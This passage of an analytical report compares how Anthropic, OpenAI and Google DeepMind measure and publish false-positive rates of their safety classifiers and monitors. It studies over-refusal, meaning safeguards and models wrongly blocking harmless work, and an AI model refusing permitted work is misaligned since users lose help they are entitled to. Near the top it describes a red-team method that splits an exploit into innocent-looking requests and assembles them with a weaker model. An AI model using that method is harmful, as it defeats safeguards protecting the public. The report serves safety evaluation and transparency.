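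Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it succeeded with help from a second, weaker model, after asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked like ordinary programming or teaching material. Anthropic's rules allow each of these pieces, so a classifier that blocked any one of them would have produced a false positive. Retraining on such attacks would face the same problem, because each request is harmless on its own even though the project as a whole is harmful.

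Together, these tests make it unlikely that Anthropic gave up much protection to achieve the 60 percent reduction, but they can't rule out a small loss. The company also chose which results to publish.

### Wrong blocks measured by a benchmark

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores on a harmless task shows how much the classifiers reduce performance. paddo points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work on the command line. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 because the cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

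The gap gives a minimum for how many tasks the classifiers disrupted:

gap in scores = share of tasks disrupted × average drop in success on those tasks

The score on a single task can't drop by more than 100 percentage points, so the classifiers must have disrupted at least 5.1 percent of tasks, if chance differences between runs are small. If Opus 4.8 still solved some of the disrupted tasks, and the average drop on them was 50 points (an invented figure), the classifiers disrupted about 10 percent of tasks (own calculations).

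Terminal-Bench tasks are difficult and involve many commands that also appear in attacks, so the rate in ordinary coding sessions is probably much lower. Still, the comparison shows that wrong blocks remained common on at least one kind of harmless work after the 60 percent reduction. It also measures the loss to the user, which a fallback rate does not. Any developer that offers the same model with and without classifiers could publish this gap for several kinds of harmless task.

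Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes as cheaper and considerably faster than its predecessor. Fable 5.1's first-stage cybersecurity screen is a probe, which Anthropic has to recheck for each new model. So the figures for Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, even if the rules are unchanged.

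## What OpenAI, Google and other developers have published

Anthropic changes its units from one release to the next, but most of its figures are percentages of real traffic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report results on test sets, which measure how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless examples but not how often it blocks real users by mistake.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

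OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor that checks all traffic to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users. A fast classifier flags passages about biology, and a reasoning model then sorts them into help with weapons, high-risk dual-use help (such as modifying a virus) and lower-risk material such as general explanations. The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so false alarms can occur at many points in one long task.

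OpenAI reports recall, the share of the target content that each stage flags, and precision, the share of flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it looks for | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Any biology | Examples resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weapons or high-risk dual-use help | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

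About 35 percent of the reasoning model's flags on the test were wrong, but the share on live traffic could be very different. The test includes jailbreaks that an earlier monitor missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. Live traffic contains far fewer attacks and far more requests that are easy to recognize as harmless.

If 2 percent of a million exchanges are about biology, then at the published recall and precision the fast classifier passes about 26,000 exchanges to the reasoning model, including about 6,900 that have nothing to do with biology. If the reasoning model wrongly flags 1 percent of the 26,000, the system wrongly blocks 260 exchanges, or about 0.03 percent of the total. If it wrongly flags 15 percent, the rate is about 0.4 percent. The published results imply the 15 percent figure for harmless test examples if a quarter of the test was harmful. These are our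 own calculations, and the shares of biology and harmful content are invented. The table is compatible with either rate on live traffic.

OpenAI says that it prioritized recall and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. Where experts disagree about the rules, it considers refusing harmless requests a more likely error than letting harmful ones through. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 179 reports, 25 of which described too much caution in safe conversations about biology. Calculating a rate from those 25 reports would require knowing how many safe conversations the red teamers had.

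OpenAI soon applied the same risk classification to gpt-5-thinking, a model for general use, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. To show whether the monitor improves from one model to the next, OpenAI would have to run both versions of the monitor on the same examples. If the test includes the last version's failures, each round adds new hard cases, so precision could fall even while the monitor gets better.

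### Cybersecurity requests sent to a weaker model

Since releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, OpenAI has used classifiers to detect suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 as a fallback. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's help page for programmers, says the company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no number, and the phrase could describe 0.01% of requests or 1%.

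The same page says the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and asks users to report mistakes through a feedback command. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also warns developers and security professionals that the safeguards may affect them while the company calibrates its classifiers. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide to OpenAI's command-line coding tool, Vaughan (2026) notes that the entire request goes to the weaker model and calls the resulting answer degraded.

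OpenAI initially relied largely on checking whole accounts, and planned to check single requests instead in most cases. With an account-level check, one mistake can also send a user's later requests to the weaker model. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of accounts, and their owners sent 20 times as many requests as the average user, the mistakes would affect 2 percent of all requests (own calculation, with invented figures). A flagged user can regain full access by verifying their identity, which lowers the share of rerouted traffic even if the classifier keeps making the same mistakes.

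At first, users saw a notice of the switch only in a test version of the command-line tool, although OpenAI planned to add notices elsewhere within days. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a harsher rule for programmers using the API, under which the company may temporarily revoke access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeds "defined thresholds". Requests then return an error instead of an answer from GPT-5.2. OpenAI still refers to such thresholds in its documentation for programmers. A count of fallbacks would leave out these suspensions, even though they can harm a business much more than a fallback does.

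In March 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to a general-purpose model in ChatGPT and the API, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Most ChatGPT users presumably ask about things other than code, so programmers would learn very little from a single rerouting figure covering both ChatGPT and the coding tool.

### Refusals by GPT-6 Astra

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles defensive work such as secure code review but blocks exploit creation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced a group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first. Refusing a professional who needs an exploit for an authorised test is therefore not a false positive.

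According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this with a chart that compares Astra with earlier models. However, OpenAI says it runs these safety evaluations without the safeguards that surround the model in production, so an answer to a harmless question counts as a success even if a classifier would have blocked it. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its main safety benchmark, which it built from difficult production cases, don't represent average traffic.

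A biology test in the same document gives some idea of how often Astra refuses specialists. It has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves. Astra scored 48.4 percent, or 63.5 percent after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment excludes refused questions, Astra refused about 24 percent of the 156 (own calculation). Some questions may involve work that OpenAI's rules restrict, so it is unclear how many refusals were mistakes.

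OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags a virologist by mistake, the model itself may refuse harmless questions that it would answer for users who aren't flagged. A count of classifier blocks would not include these refusals, even though a classifier's mistake may have caused them.

### Google DeepMind's tests of probes for Gemini

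Google DeepMind has published more detail on false positives than OpenAI has for its biology monitor. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold for detecting cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted error. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of 10 points in the rate of missed attacks.

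The weights count one percentage point of false positives as much as 10 points of missed attacks. This favours ordinary users less than it seems to, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If 10 in every million exchanges are attacks, one point of false positives is about 10,000 wrong blocks and 10 points of missed attacks is one attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 wrong blocks. If 1,000 in every million are attacks, it counts as much as about 100 (own calculations).

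Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. The table shows the effect on the type of probe they selected.

| Test set | Error with a weight of 1 | Error with a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
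| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The change roughly halved missed short attacks but more than tripled false positives on ordinary prompts. It is a rare published example of a developer deciding how many more wrong blocks to accept in order to catch more attacks, and giving figures for both.

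Kramár and colleagues trained the probe partly on traffic from one Google product and tested it on ordinary coding prompts from another. Coding prompts make the test harder because they are easier to mistake for cyberattacks than, for example, requests for recipes. The test has 33,132 short prompts and 812 long ones. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to real coding questions until the average length exceeded 900,000 tokens. The sets of harmless security prompts are apparently much smaller. The percentages fit 10 errors in 149 questions and 7 in 61 conversations (own calculation), so those error rates are very uncertain.

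The 0.7 percent for ordinary short prompts is 14 times the rate Anthropic reported for its final system in January 2026, but Gemini doesn't necessarily block more. Anthropic's system screens for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which have much less in common with everyday programming than the requests Gemini's probe is meant to detect. The 0.7 percent is also for a probe without a second stage. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't report how many live requests those probes flag.

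### How the published figures compare

The table covers the documents discussed so far. It leaves out Meta and Microsoft, whose publications were not checked for such figures.

| Developer and safeguard | Measure | Data | Unit | Compared between versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons classifiers | Refusal rate or increase | Production traffic | Conversation or query | Yes, but the unit and rules changed |
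| Anthropic, Fable fallbacks | Percentage reduction | Internal tests across its products | Fallback or intervention | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology monitor | Precision and recall | Production-like and deliberately hard examples | Prompt or answer | Not in the ChatGPT agent card |
| OpenAI, cyber rerouting | "Very small portion" | Expected live traffic | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Chart of harmless requests refused | Evaluation prompts | Answer | Yes, but without production classifiers |
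| Google DeepMind, cyber probes | False-positive rate by type of prompt | Stored traffic, expert-written and synthetic prompts | Prompt | Compares designs, not product releases |

Only Anthropic's rows include a rate measured on live traffic. Google DeepMind explains most clearly which harmless prompts get misclassified, and OpenAI says most explicitly that it trades precision for recall. A customer couldn't use these figures to choose the product least likely to interrupt harmless work.

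### Reasons for withholding the figures

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report, because the full version contains information that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the monitor's instructions, its exact thresholds and examples of what gets past it, but a weak reason to withhold an overall false-positive rate. An attacker who knows that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of harmless requests still doesn't know how to write a prompt that it will miss.

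Publishing detailed rates carries more risk. If a developer published weekly rates and the share of harmless toxicology requests it blocked fell from 5 to 1 percent, attackers could guess that it had loosened that classifier and concentrate on it. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing quarterly figures for broad subjects instead. Attackers can also find a loosened classifier by sending requests themselves, so they would probably learn little from delayed figures.

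Privacy is a reason not to publish users' conversations, especially the flagged ones, which may contain medical details or unpublished research. A percentage based on millions of exchanges reveals nothing about any one person, but one based on a small group could. For example, if only a few of a product's customers work on a particular virus, a block rate for that subject could reveal what they are doing.

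Developers also have a commercial reason not to publish these rates. The first company to publish a rate for every subject would show competitors its weaknesses, while a company that promised only a "very small" effect would look better. Common definitions would reduce this problem, because companies could then publish comparable figures at the same time.

The case for publishing is that people outside the company bear much of the harm from wrong blocks and have no other way to learn how common they are. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often it will refuse clinical questions. A government that asks for a stricter classifier needs to know how much harmless work it will interrupt. Regular figures would also show a slow rise in wrong blocks over several retraining rounds, even though the increase in each round might look acceptable by itself.

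### What an outside auditor would need

To check a claimed rate, an auditor would first need to know which products and dates it covers, whether it counts requests or accounts, and whether it includes fallbacks, suspensions and refusals by the model. The auditor would also need access to the logs, or to a sample drawn under supervision, because a developer that chooses the sample can leave out the customers it blocks most often. The records should identify the classifier version and threshold behind each decision. Otherwise, the figure for a month that includes a retraining round could combine two quite different rates.

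The auditor would have to read only a small number of conversations. Suppose a classifier flagged 1,000 of 2 million exchanges in a month, and experts read a random 200 of those flagged and find that the rules allow 180 of them. The false-positive rate is then about 0.045 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.043 to 0.047 percent (own calculation with invented counts). If a business customer doesn't let the developer keep its text, the auditor could still count the flags, which gives an upper limit on the rate.

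Experts can label these exchanges only if they know the developer's written rules. OpenAI has already given the UK AI Security Institute, in confidence, the text of its policy and the reasoning of its biology monitor. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI then patched. An auditor could use the same access to find out why the monitor blocks harmless requests. The auditor should also see how many attacks the classifier catches at the same threshold.

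Outsiders can measure some of this without special access. OpenAI's API logs record which model answered each request, so researchers could send the same harmless coding tasks every month and count how many fell back to another model. They would have to spread the tasks over many accounts, because a few flags on one account could affect all its later requests. Such a test could detect a change between versions, but not the overall rate that users experience.
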